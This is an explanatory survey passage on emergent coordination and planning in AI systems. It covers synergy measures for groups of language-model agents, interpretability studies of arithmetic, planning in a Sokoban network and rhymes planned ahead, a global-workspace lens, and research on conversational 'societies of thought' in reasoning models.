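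Agents that all reason alike get stuck when their guesses must add up to a target. If the target is 203 and all ten agents guess 20, the total is 200, which is too low. If they all then guess 21, the total is 210, which is too high. To win, they have to guess differently, for example with three on 21 and seven on 20. In trial runs, each additional agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%, and raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased them by about 50%, presumably because randomness makes copies of one model behave less alike.

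The main experiment used OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 at a temperature of 1, with 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the Plain condition, the prompt explained the game and recommended binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The Persona condition also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third condition kept the personas and added an instruction to use theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and will do. Agents were to consider what the others might guess and what roles they might be playing, and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

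Estimates of information from short records tend to be too high, because some chance patterns look like real ones. Riedl therefore compared each group's record with shuffled versions of it, which served as null models. One kind of shuffle exchanged the guesses among the agents within each round, which kept the round's total but removed any lasting roles. The other rearranged short blocks of rounds, which left each round intact but disrupted the link between earlier and later behaviour. If the real record scores well above its shuffled versions, it probably contains structure that the shuffling destroyed.

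The table shows some of the results. All entries except the percentages are p-values, and a small p-value means that a result that strong would be unlikely if there were no effect. Most of the analyses sorted guesses into two levels, high and low, but two rows use three.

| Measurement | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion (Ψ) above the shuffled baseline | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
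| Share of groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Pairwise synergy, three levels, time trends removed | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
| Pairwise synergy, three levels, independent searchers as baseline | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |
| Information that three agents jointly carry about the next group error | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Riedl concludes that the groups have the capacity for emergence in all three conditions. The evidence comes mostly from pooling many groups. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the practical criterion at the 5% level, fewer than expected by chance, though the pooled scores were above the shuffled baseline.

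The two rows with three levels contradict each other. One analysis removed steady trends from each agent's guesses, and only the Plain and Persona groups passed. The other subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that carry out binary search and ignore everyone else, and only the theory-of-mind groups passed. Riedl regards the simulated searchers as the stricter baseline, since they remove whatever independent agents would do anyway, and attributes the theory-of-mind groups' failure in the first analysis to sparse data. That explanation is plausible, and the simulated searchers deal better with the problem of the coins on the table. But under this stricter baseline, the pairwise synergy in the Plain and Persona groups may have been only the result of agents following the same feedback separately.

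The conditions differed more clearly in how often agents settled into consistent patterns, with some regularly guessing higher than others. This was more likely when agents had personas, and most common in the theory-of-mind groups. Riedl could predict a group's next error from three agents' guesses only in the theory-of-mind groups, and even there the three guesses predicted it no better than the best pair of them. These groups' stability therefore came largely from redundancy, as agents aligned with the common signal, and not from more complicated coordination.

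The prompt included an instruction to complement the group and gave guessing higher or lower as examples of roles, so the complementary roles came at least partly from following instructions. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the personas, because no condition had the instruction without the personas. It does show that changing the prompt's wording can alter how a group coordinates, even if the agents never exchange messages.

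Success rates did not differ significantly between the three conditions. To test whether synergy helps, Riedl measured synergy and redundancy in the first ten rounds only, because groups that fail keep playing and have longer to develop structure. About 23% of groups had finished before then, so Riedl reweighted the rest to compensate. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but their interaction did (β = 0.24 on the log-odds scale, p = 0.014). Each additional unit of redundancy multiplies the odds ratio for a unit of synergy by e^0.24, or about 1.27. Riedl's explanation is that a group needs agents who agree on the goal and contribute different things towards it.

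This is an association, since nobody assigned groups to have more or less synergy. The estimated effect of the theory-of-mind prompt on performance through increased synergy fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). Riedl also states that the study isn't meant to show that a group beats a single agent. In this game a group presumably wouldn't, because an agent that controlled the whole total could find any number from 0 to 500 by binary search in at most nine guesses.

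Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, won at most 14% of their games. The larger Llama 3.1 70B, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3 won between 51% and 75%. All three showed evidence of pairwise synergy when Riedl combined the tests on individual groups, but on the practical criterion the combined result for Gemini was not significant (p = 0.662). Some Qwen3 agents never produced a guess. After feedback that 8 was too low and 9 too high, they kept searching for a whole number in between and failed to account for changes in the other agents' guesses. Riedl had to add a line to the prompt telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

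### How much depends on the researcher's choices

Synergy depends on what counts as a part. In the exclusive-or example, one could instead describe the two coins by the result of the first coin and whether the coins match. This description contains the same facts, but its second part alone now gives the target, so the synergy falls from 1 bit to zero. Mediano and colleagues consider this a feature of the theory, arguing that conclusions about how wholes relate to parts should change if the parts do. Their argument works well for agents, which run separately and have obvious boundaries, but it is less convincing inside a network, where a part could be a single artificial neuron, a larger unit or a whole layer.

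The result also depends on the target and the timescale. Riedl used two targets, the agents' joint next guesses and the group's error, and looked one round ahead. That timescale suits a game in which groups swing between guessing too high and too low, but it could miss coordination that develops over several rounds.

Disagreement about how to define redundancy is harder to settle, because no definition has every property one would want. The coins on the table scored 1 bit of synergy because the two measures treat equal amounts of information as the same information. Each coin provides 1 bit about the pair, so the measures count a bit as shared, even though the two bits concern different coins. The proposed identity axiom prevents this by requiring the redundancy of two sources about the pair they form to equal the mutual information between them, which is zero for independent coins. But *Reconsidering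 unique information* (2014) proved that with more than two sources, no measure can satisfy both this axiom and Williams and Beer's axioms while keeping every part non-negative. Researchers have to give up one of these properties, and Riedl and Rosas advise them to choose according to the data and the problem.

Most applications also consider only pairs of sources, because the number of terms in the decomposition grows so fast that a full calculation is impractical for six or more. Riedl's emergence capacity scores cover two agents at a time. The finding that synergy is concentrated in the middle layers of language models, which Riedl and Rosas use as another example, is also based on pairs. If the target is the parity of three coins, a study of pairs would find nothing, because any two of the coins provide 0 bits about it. The practical criterion can detect such cases, but only if redundancy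 doesn't hide them.

Even a correct measurement of synergy would not establish intelligence. An exclusive-or gate, which takes only a few transistors, has a full bit of synergy but no intelligence. Riedl notes that synergy also arises in simple models of how behaviour spreads from person to person and does not imply sophisticated thought. At most, synergy is a necessary condition for collective intelligence, and it can be easy to satisfy. Suppose that two visitors to the show in Plymouth, who never met, made equally informative guesses with independent errors. Under the minimum mutual information measure, everything that the second guess adds would count as synergy.

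One objection Riedl and Rosas address is that simpler measures would do. They reply that mutual information alone can't distinguish synergy from redundancy. The O-information, a popular alternative for large systems, gives the balance between the two as a single number, so a score near zero could mean that a system has neither or plenty of both. Other methods test whether a pattern reduces to interactions between pairs, or look for summary variables inside a network, but they don't classify the information as shared or joint. Riedl and Rosas don't want to replace any of these methods. They present the decomposition as a vocabulary for describing what the simpler measures capture, and say it is useful even when nobody can calculate it in full.

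That is a reasonable defence, but it is hard to reconcile with their claim to offer a falsifiable criterion, because a vocabulary can't be wrong about a particular system. A claim becomes testable only once somebody has fixed the parts, the target, the timescale and the measure of redundancy. Riedl and Rosas accept this, and ask researchers to report these choices, try at least one alternative to each, and check their software on simple cases such as exclusive-or. They also argue that their criterion, unlike the emergent abilities described by Wei and colleagues, doesn't depend on how performance is scored. But the other choices can matter just as much. In Riedl's own data, changing the baseline reversed which conditions passed.

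## How one network produces ordered behaviour from many parts

A network can write a rhyming couplet or solve a puzzle even though its designers built no planner into it. To check whether training produced a planner, we need a definition of planning that doesn't depend on the network's design. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) defines a system as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. A whole network could meet these three conditions even if no single part holds the goal and directs the rest.

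### A running state that every part can read

Most large language models are transformers, networks that process text through a stack of layers. For each token, a transformer keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) called the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, the residual stream contains little more than the identity of the token, but the layers add to it until it contains enough information to predict the next token.

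Attention heads bring in information from elsewhere in the text. A head compares the current position with each earlier one, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and blends information from those positions in those proportions. The rest of a layer is usually a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons responds to some pattern in the vector and adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by the strength of the response. If h is the residual stream at one position, a typical layer carries out two updates:

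h′ = h + Σⱼ headⱼ

h″ = h′ + Σₙ aₙvₙ

Here headⱼ is the output of attention head j, aₙ is neuron n's response to h′, and vₙ is the vector the neuron adds. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the result into a score for every possible next token. Apart from some rescaling, each score is therefore a sum of contributions from all the heads and neurons.

No part of the network directs the others. An early attention head can influence a later neuron only by changing the vector that the neuron receives, much as one termite influences another by changing the nest. Unlike termites, which can return to the same spot until the work is finished, the layers act on each token in a fixed order, once each.

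### Why routing is not planning

A mixture-of-experts model contains a part that does seem to assign work. In some of its layers, several separate MLPs, called experts, take the place of a single one. A small trained component, the router, gives each expert a score for the current token, and the layer runs only the experts with the highest scores. It then adds up their outputs:

output = Σᵢ gᵢ(h) Eᵢ(h)

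The sum covers only the chosen experts, Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ(h) is its weight. One common method turns the scores into weights with the same formula that turns token scores into probabilities.

The router meets one part of the definition of a central planner, since it determines which experts act, but it doesn't meet the three conditions for planning. It usually computes its scores by multiplying the current vector by a matrix, without listing future actions or predicting what would follow from choosing one expert over another. It selects again for the next token, and the next router in the network makes its own selection. If the vector already contains a plan, that plan may affect the router's selection, but another part of the network must have produced it.

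Routing creates a division of labour. Riedl and Rosas give it as an example of how parts can come to differ through learning, without an engineer assigning them roles. The experts specialise because training adjusts them and the router together.

### Arithmetic from many partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, tested whether four language models solve problems such as "226 − 68 =" by a procedure, such as working through the digits from right to left. To find which parts of a model were involved, they ran it on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved the output of one part. They then inserted that output while the model worked on the original problem. If the probability of 158 fell or that of 38 rose, the part helped produce the answer.

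In Llama 3 8B, the model the researchers examined most closely, a few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign. MLPs in the second half of the network then produced the answer. When the researchers replaced the output of all other parts with average values, the model kept 96% of its performance. The later MLPs needed only about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, to produce the answer.

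The researchers found no neuron that carries out the subtraction. One neuron responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. In a simplified example, one group of neurons raises the scores of answers from 150 to 180, another raises the scores of those from 140 to 165, and a third raises the scores of those ending in 8. Only 158 gets a higher score from all three, so adding up their contributions identifies the answer even though no single group does.

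Experiments that disable neurons support this account. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed one type of rule, accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on other problems. Switching off neurons whose rules applied to a particular problem also reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number whose rules did not apply. In every training snapshot of Pythia-6.9B they tested, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

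The model's mistakes also fit this account. More rules applied, on average, to the problems it got wrong than to those it got right, but together the rules boosted the correct answer slightly less. A missing rule was therefore not the usual cause of failure.

These models read numbers up to several digits long as single tokens, which makes working digit by digit harder. Nikankin and colleagues note that a model that reads single digits might work differently. They also devised their categories of rules by looking at the neurons' responses, so they may have missed patterns that people don't easily recognise, although 91% of the important neurons fitted a category. Whether or not a collection of partial rules is more than pattern matching, it is not planning, because nothing in it represents a future action or compares possible outcomes.

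### Where heads carry information jointly

The arithmetic study traced contributions to one answer. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) instead looked for where in a network the parts together carry information that they don't carry separately. They gave models prompts ranging from grammar corrections to imaginative writing, and had the models generate 100 tokens in reply to each. At every token, they recorded the length of each attention head's output vector as a measure of how active the head was. For DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, they recorded the experts' outputs instead.

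The researchers used a version of the decomposition in the previous section to estimate, for every pair of heads, the synergy and the redundancy that persisted from one token to the next. They averaged each head's values over all its pairs, ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted one rank from the other. In models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, the middle layers were mostly synergistic and the early and late layers were mostly redundant. They call the middle layers a synergistic core.

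The core develops during training. Networks with random weights don't have it, and in Pythia-1B the pattern was absent at the earliest training steps and appeared gradually. The transformer architecture alone therefore doesn't explain it.

To test whether the core matters, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues disabled heads or experts one after another, starting with the most synergistic. This shifted the model's next-token probabilities further from those of the intact model on the same text than disabling parts in random order did. In another test, they added random noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads, and accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell more than when they did the same to random heads. Adding noise to the redundant heads had the smallest effect.

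They also trained parts of a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. With reinforcement learning, updating only the more synergistic half of the heads improved accuracy more than updating the redundant half or a random half. With supervised training on worked solutions, it made no significant difference which heads were updated. They suggest that reinforcement learning favours generalisation and supervised training favours memorisation, but they tested this on only one model.

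The experiments show that the synergistic heads are important, but not that synergy is the reason. These heads are mostly in the middle layers, where damage might be more harmful regardless of what information the heads share. Comparing more and less synergistic heads within a single layer would help separate the two explanations. The study also left out MLPs in all models except DeepSeek V2 Lite, although Nikankin and colleagues found that MLPs perform most of the computation in arithmetic.

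If Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues are right, the core is a region where the network brings information together. Such a region could be useful for planning, but it isn't evidence of planning, since they did not look for representations of future actions.

### Plans inside a Sokoban-playing network

Bush and colleagues did look for such representations in a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player moves around an 8 × 8 grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push may make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by model-free reinforcement learning, so it has no separate component for simulating the results of its moves. It has three layers and updates its internal state three times before each move.

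The researchers guessed that a plan might consist of small predictions about individual squares. One is the direction from which the player will next step onto the square, if it ever does, and the other is the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read these predictions from the network's internal state. The probes did much better than similar probes given only the board, so they were not just computing the solution themselves.

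Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. In some games, the network began with an obvious but blocked route and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player wait for five moves at the start, the network had 15 extra updates, and the plans they read from it better predicted its later actions.

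To find out whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. A probe recognises a prediction by measuring the network's state along a particular direction, w. Adding that direction to the state at one square should make the network represent the prediction there:

g′ = g + w

The researchers designed two sets of 200 levels, counting rotations and reflections. In one set, the player can reach the boxes by a short or a long route. In the other, the player can push one of the boxes to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network used the short route. The researchers added the direction for "never" to squares on the short route and the direction for a move or push at the start of the long route. They counted the intervention as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used directions of similar size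 from untrained probes.

| Layer changed | Player takes the long route | Same test with untrained probes | Box takes the long route | Same test with untrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls varied widely between untrained probes, so the box result for the first layer is less convincing than the others. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the rest of the plan also changed to match the new route, so it is unlikely that they had simply pushed the player into one wrong step.

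This is strong evidence that the network forms plans and that they influence its moves. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which the network replaces a bad route with a better one. Still, the network began to benefit from extra waiting time as it developed representations of future moves during training, as one would expect if it uses the time to improve its plan.

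The plan is spread over the network's internal map of the board. The prediction for a square is stored mostly at the matching position, and probes that also read the neighbouring positions did only slightly better. The network therefore plans without a central planner. Its designers helped by giving it a grid-shaped memory and repeated updates, which suit a search for routes. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in another type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether networks in general learn to plan.

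### A rhyme chosen before the line

A language model can plan ahead even though it writes one token at a time. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, Anthropic's researchers found candidate rhymes for "grab it" inside the model at the line break, before it had written any of the next line. The model then wrote that line to end in "rabbit".

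Finding a rhyme inside the model doesn't prove that it shapes the line. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in a similar couplet by replacing the rhyme. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects what the model writes then and later:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, h_final,t′ is its final value at the same position or a later one, and E is an average over positions and a thousand texts. J_ℓ gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the residual stream along the direction for "fight" makes the model more likely to write "fight" at some point, though not necessarily next.

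The researchers gave the model the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "fight" and "light" directions, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged, and the model ended the line with "morning light" instead. The swap affected more than the choice of the last word, because it also changed "coming" to "morning", which the model writes before the rhyme.

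Training to predict the next token can plausibly produce this behaviour. A writer who has a rhyme in mind chooses earlier words to lead up to it, so a model that can guess the rhyme will predict those words better. The couplet is a single example, though, and it shows less than the Sokoban experiments do. The model represented a future word and adjusted its writing to fit, but the example doesn't show that it predicted how alternative endings would turn out.

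### Is a shared workspace a central controller?

The couplet is part of a larger argument by Gurnee and colleagues that language models have something like the global workspace proposed in neuroscience. In that theory, many specialised processes run in parallel in the brain, and information becomes available for deliberate reasoning and speech when it reaches a workspace that they can all use. Gurnee and colleagues identify a model's workspace with the small part of the residual stream that their lens can translate into words. They take no position on whether models have experiences.

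Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. From roughly a third of the way through the network until shortly before the end, about 25 word directions were typically active at once. They accounted for less than 10% of the variation in the residual stream, but changing them could redirect the model's reasoning. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6. In 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate fact, such replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

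The same replacement of "France" with "China" made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. This method succeeded in 76 of 192 tests with countries, months, animals and numbers, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It failed most often where the original concept was barely present in the workspace, and it worked poorly for numbers written as words. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, which would fit the partial rules that Nikankin and colleagues found, or it may represent them in a form that the lens can't read.

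In one experiment, the workspace looked somewhat like a controller. The model read a record of earlier choices, was told that the last result had made it happy or sad, and then had to choose A or B. The lens showed words for repeating the choice in one case and for switching in the other. Swapping these representations reversed the choice in both cases. Representations in the workspace therefore specified a strategy, and the rest of the network acted on it.

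Much of the model's work does not depend on the workspace. While the model read a Spanish passage, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace. The model then named a French author when asked for one who wrote in the passage's language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. Suppressing the ten strongest word directions at each position, over enough layers, reduced accuracy on questions with an intermediate step almost to zero, but had very little effect on classifying the sentiment of a text or answering multiple-choice questions.

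A controller would also have to select what goes into the workspace and assign tasks to the other parts. Gurnee and colleagues have not identified how concepts enter the workspace, and a concept's effect there depends on which parts read it. Similarly, the price of tin in Hayek's example changes what many buyers do without anyone giving them orders. The workspace can also put steps in order without a scheduler. When a larger model, Opus 4.5, calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 becoming prominent at successively later layers. A layer can use 21 only after earlier layers have produced it.

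The evidence therefore supports a shared workspace more than a central controller, although the workspace can contain a plan, such as a rhyme. The lens also gives an incomplete picture, because it covers only concepts with single-token names and doesn't show how they relate to each other. For example, it might list both "spider" and "legs" without showing that the legs belong to the spider.

### No designed planner does not mean no planner

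Nobody wrote the rule that made "fight" influence the words before it, or the rule that extends a Sokoban route backward from its target. Anthropic's post *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* explains that language models learn their own strategies during training instead of being programmed directly by people. Training can build the ability to look ahead if it improves a network's predictions or earns it more reward, whether or not the designers intended it.

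A design without a planning component is therefore poor evidence that a network doesn't plan. Bush and colleagues note that networks of the kind they studied outperform MuZero at Sokoban, even though MuZero has an explicit search procedure and a learned model of its environment. But skilled play doesn't prove that a network plans, because a large enough set of partial rules could also produce it. The more informative test is to change the suspected plan and see whether the actions leading up to the goal change with it, as they did for the rhyme and the Sokoban routes.

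Showing that a network has no plan is harder than showing that it has one. Bush and colleagues found a plan because they guessed correctly that the network would store predictions square by square. A probe for the wrong concept would have found little, even if the network had planned every move.

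## Several voices within one model's reasoning

A network's layers act on each token only once, but a model that writes out its reasoning can return to an earlier result by reading it again. The resulting traces often look like an argument between people, with sentences that begin with "Wait" and reject the previous step. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. They argue that these models do better partly because their traces simulate an exchange between differing perspectives, and not only because the traces are longer.

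The term "society of thought" echoes "society of mind", the phrase the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky used in the 1980s to describe intelligence as an emergent property of many interacting agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists systems that apply his idea by having separately run models debate each other. In the traces that Kim and colleagues studied, a single model writes the whole exchange.

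### Counting the signs of conversation

Kim and colleagues gave six models 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following, and had them write out their reasoning. Two were reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. Their counterparts, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-IT, came from the same respective base models but had been trained to follow instructions, not to reason at length. A judge model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted four conversational behaviours in each reasoning trace.

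To compare the models, the researchers fitted this equation:

Y_ij = α + Σₘ βₘMₘ + γ log(L_ij) + μᵢ + ε_ij

Y_ij is 1 if trace j on problem i shows a behaviour more than once, and 0 otherwise. Mₘ indicates which model wrote the trace, L_ij is the trace's length in words, and μᵢ accounts for differences between problems. The coefficient βₘ is the difference between a model and its counterpart after adjusting for length and problem. A value of 0.345 means the behaviour is 34.5 percentage points more likely to appear more than once in the model's traces than in its counterpart's.

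| Behaviour | Example | DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B against Qwen-2.5-32B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking and answering a question | "Why...? Because..." | 0.345 | 0.459 |
| Shift of perspective | Moving to a different approach | 0.213 | 0.378 |
| Conflict of perspectives | "Wait, that can't be right..." | Not listed | 0.293 |
| Reconciliation | "So perhaps both are true if..." | 0.191 | 0.344 |

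The paper's main text does not list conflict among the significant differences for DeepSeek-R1, which is surprising for a theory about disagreement. A second coding scheme, designed for human group discussions, did find more disagreement, tension and antagonism in that model's traces (0.162). Adjusting for length is necessary because a longer trace has more room for every behaviour, but the adjustment is least reliable if the two models seldom write traces of similar length.

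The judge's counts agreed reasonably well with a human rater's. Agreement averaged 0.756, where 1 is perfect, across the four behaviours and the four broader types of role from the second scheme. For the behaviours alone, it ranged from 0.634 for questions and answers to 0.864 for conflict. This shows that the judge and a human rater find roughly the same amount of apparent disagreement in a text, but it does not show that the text contains two parties who disagree.

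The judge also divided each trace into perspectives. *A Closer Look at the Societies of Thought Paper*, a review on the forum LessWrong, estimates from the published plots that reasoning models averaged 2.9 perspectives per trace and the other models 1.4. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." The judge found seven perspectives in its trace and only one in DeepSeek-V3's. One of the seven proposed alternatives, and another objected when a proposal added "deep-seated", which was not in the original.

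To validate this method, Kim and colleagues removed the speakers' names from transcripts of 1,196 human debates. The judge's estimate of the number of speakers correlated with the true number at 0.86. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the test didn't measure how often the judge would mistake one person's second thoughts for several voices. Transcripts of individuals solving problems aloud would have been a useful control.

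Kim and colleagues also estimated how much of the reasoning models' advantage in accuracy comes from conversation. They attributed 0.07 of the total advantage of 0.26 to conversational behaviours and roles, and another 0.01 to conversation that led to strategies such as checking and backtracking. Those strategies contributed approximately nothing on their own, and a further 0.06 was unexplained. These parts add up to only 0.14, so the breakdown doesn't account for the total. The near-zero estimate for checking is also hard to believe, and may mean that the conversational categories already include most of the checking.

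### Steering a model towards "Oh!"

Counting can't show that conversation improves reasoning, so Kim and colleagues intervened inside DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. They tested it on Countdown puzzles, in which the player combines given numbers by basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's internal state into many features, each ideally responding to one recognisable pattern. The researchers chose one of the 32,768 features of a middle layer. It responds to expressions of surprise or realisation, such as "Oh!", and about 66% of the passages that activated it were conversational. They added the feature's direction to the model's internal state at every token it wrote, much as Bush and colleagues did to change the Sokoban network's plans, and varied the strength.

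Accuracy on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1% to 54.8% at a steering strength of 10 and fell to 23.8% at −10. All four conversational behaviours became more frequent with positive steering and less frequent with negative steering, even after adjusting for length.

The feature clearly affects performance, but conversation may not be the reason. Positive steering also added nearly six checks per trace, along with more backtracking. In Kim and colleagues' printed example, the task is to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. The unsteered model breaks the rules by introducing numbers such as 2.5, and after a few steps it submits an expression that doesn't equal 75. The steered model tries one combination after another until it finds (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). A model that keeps searching will solve more puzzles like this whether or not its trace sounds like a conversation.

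The researchers attribute about 22% of the gain to checking and three related strategies. They call the rest a direct effect of steering, but that only means their counts of those four strategies don't explain it.

The paper also compares 300 randomly chosen conversational features with 300 randomly chosen non-conversational ones, each on 16 puzzles. Steering the conversational features improved accuracy by 4.17 percentage points more than steering the others. However, the conversational features also had to be active near the start of sentences, and the paper describes no such requirement for the others, so some of the difference could come from changing how sentences begin. The 4.17-point difference is also much smaller than the 27.7 points gained with the "Oh!" feature, so that feature is not typical of conversational features.

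Another result seems to link the voices more closely to the network's internal activity. Positive steering activated a wider range of features related to personality and expertise, again after an adjustment for length. But the personality category includes a feature for informal expressions of confusion or frustration, which a trace full of "Hmm" would probably activate without any change of personality. According to *A Closer Look at the Societies of Thought Paper*, the steering experiment can't rule out that a hidden process independently produces both the dialogue and the better reasoning.

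### Rewarding only the answer

Reinforcement learning offers a different test, because a model may develop conversational behaviour without anyone asking for it. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B, a small base model, on Countdown for 250 steps with the reward

R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format

The accuracy score is 1 for a correct answer, and the format score is 1 if the model puts its reasoning and its answer in the required places. Neither score depends on conversation. The model's accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%, while question-and-answer exchanges and conflicts of perspective became more common. Shifts of perspective increased until about step 160 and then declined. Reconciliation barely increased, which the researchers take as a sign that the approaches compete rather than combine.

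An annotated trace from step 120 shows what some of these counts include. The model lists four combinations of numbers and notes after each that the result isn't 14. The judge counted this passage as four questions with answers, four shifts of perspective, four conflicts and four checks, although each "conflict of perspectives" here is simply a failed check. It attributed the next sentence, a remark that none of the combinations seems to work, to a second persona. In this training run, rewarding correct answers was enough to produce what the judge labels as dialogue, but much of the increase may be an increase in checking.

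### Dialogue or monologue as starting data

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues gave models examples to imitate before reinforcement learning began. A larger model wrote dialogues between two, three or four personas, and the researchers selected 600 that reached correct solutions. They also obtained correct solutions to the same problems written in a single voice.

After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 38% of the puzzles if it had first been trained on worked examples written as dialogues, and 28% if the examples were monologues. *A Closer Look at the Societies of Thought Paper* reports 6% for the model trained without such examples, so most of the early advantage came from having worked examples of either kind. Llama-3.2-3B, another small model, solved 40% at step 150 after starting with dialogues and about 18% after starting with monologues.

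The paper is inconsistent about final accuracy. In the main text, models that started with dialogue end up more accurate, but in a caption the two versions eventually converge. According to the LessWrong review, the plots show near-convergence for Qwen and none for Llama. On that reading, dialogue speeds up learning in both models but improves final accuracy only in Llama.

The sample traces suggest that the dialogues and monologues differed in more than format, although the review calls this comparison perhaps the strongest single piece of evidence in the paper because only the format differed. In the dialogue, one participant calculates 5 × 4 = 20 and notices that the target is 32, and another offers to recalculate. The monologue goes straight to the solution and verifies it once at the end. If these samples are typical, the dialogues also taught the model to recover from a failed attempt.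 A better control would be a monologue with the same mistakes and corrections. If dialogue still did better, the case that separate voices help would be much stronger.

The researchers then tested whether the benefit carries over to another subject. When the task was to classify political claims as true, half true or false, models first trained on Countdown dialogues learned faster than models without that initial training. The test didn't include models first trained on monologues, so training on any kind of written-out reasoning might have had the same effect.

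### Checking without the conversational words

Language models learn from text in which people often introduce a correction with "wait" or "but", so reasoning that reads like dialogue may only reflect how people write when they check their work and backtrack. *Aha-Flow Distillation* (2026) treats "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" as signs that a model is revising its reasoning or changing strategy, and *Oops, Wait* (2026) cites several earlier studies that link such words to reasoning. If the words themselves matter, preventing a model from writing them should make its reasoning worse.

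Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, did this with two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. At each step, they set the probability of completing any of several dozen words to zero. The words included "wait", "maybe", "we" and "Oh", which the feature in the steering experiment responds to.

| Test | 1.5 billion parameters, before and after the ban | 7 billion parameters, before and after the ban |
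|---|---|---|
| Varied reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 28.0% → 28.5% | 63.7% → 66.0% |
| Academic questions (MMLU-Pro) | 7.7% → 8.9% | 38.7% → 41.5% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 15.1% → 10.1% | 21.6% → 23.4% |
| Primary-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 78.6% → 75.6% | 91.2% → 89.5% |

The ban did no harm on the general tests, but accuracy fell in three of the four mathematical comparisons. The competition test has only 30 problems. Banning random words gave lower scores than banning the conversational ones, so restricting the vocabulary does not by itself explain the results. The models still checked their work under the ban. In one trace, a model wrote that there must be a mistake in its understanding, reread the problem and corrected its answer. On primary-school mathematics, almost all of the larger model's answers that had contained checking before the ban still did.

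By contrast, when the larger model was merely asked to avoid these words, many of its answers on the same test no longer contained any checking, and accuracy fell to 87.7%. This fits the view that checking matters more than the words that usually accompany it.

Both models were small, and Yu and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens, so the ban might have helped partly by leaving the models more room to finish their answers. The results don't refute the whole theory, since a model could compare different approaches in impersonal language, but they make it harder to treat conversational wording as evidence that a model is reasoning as a group.

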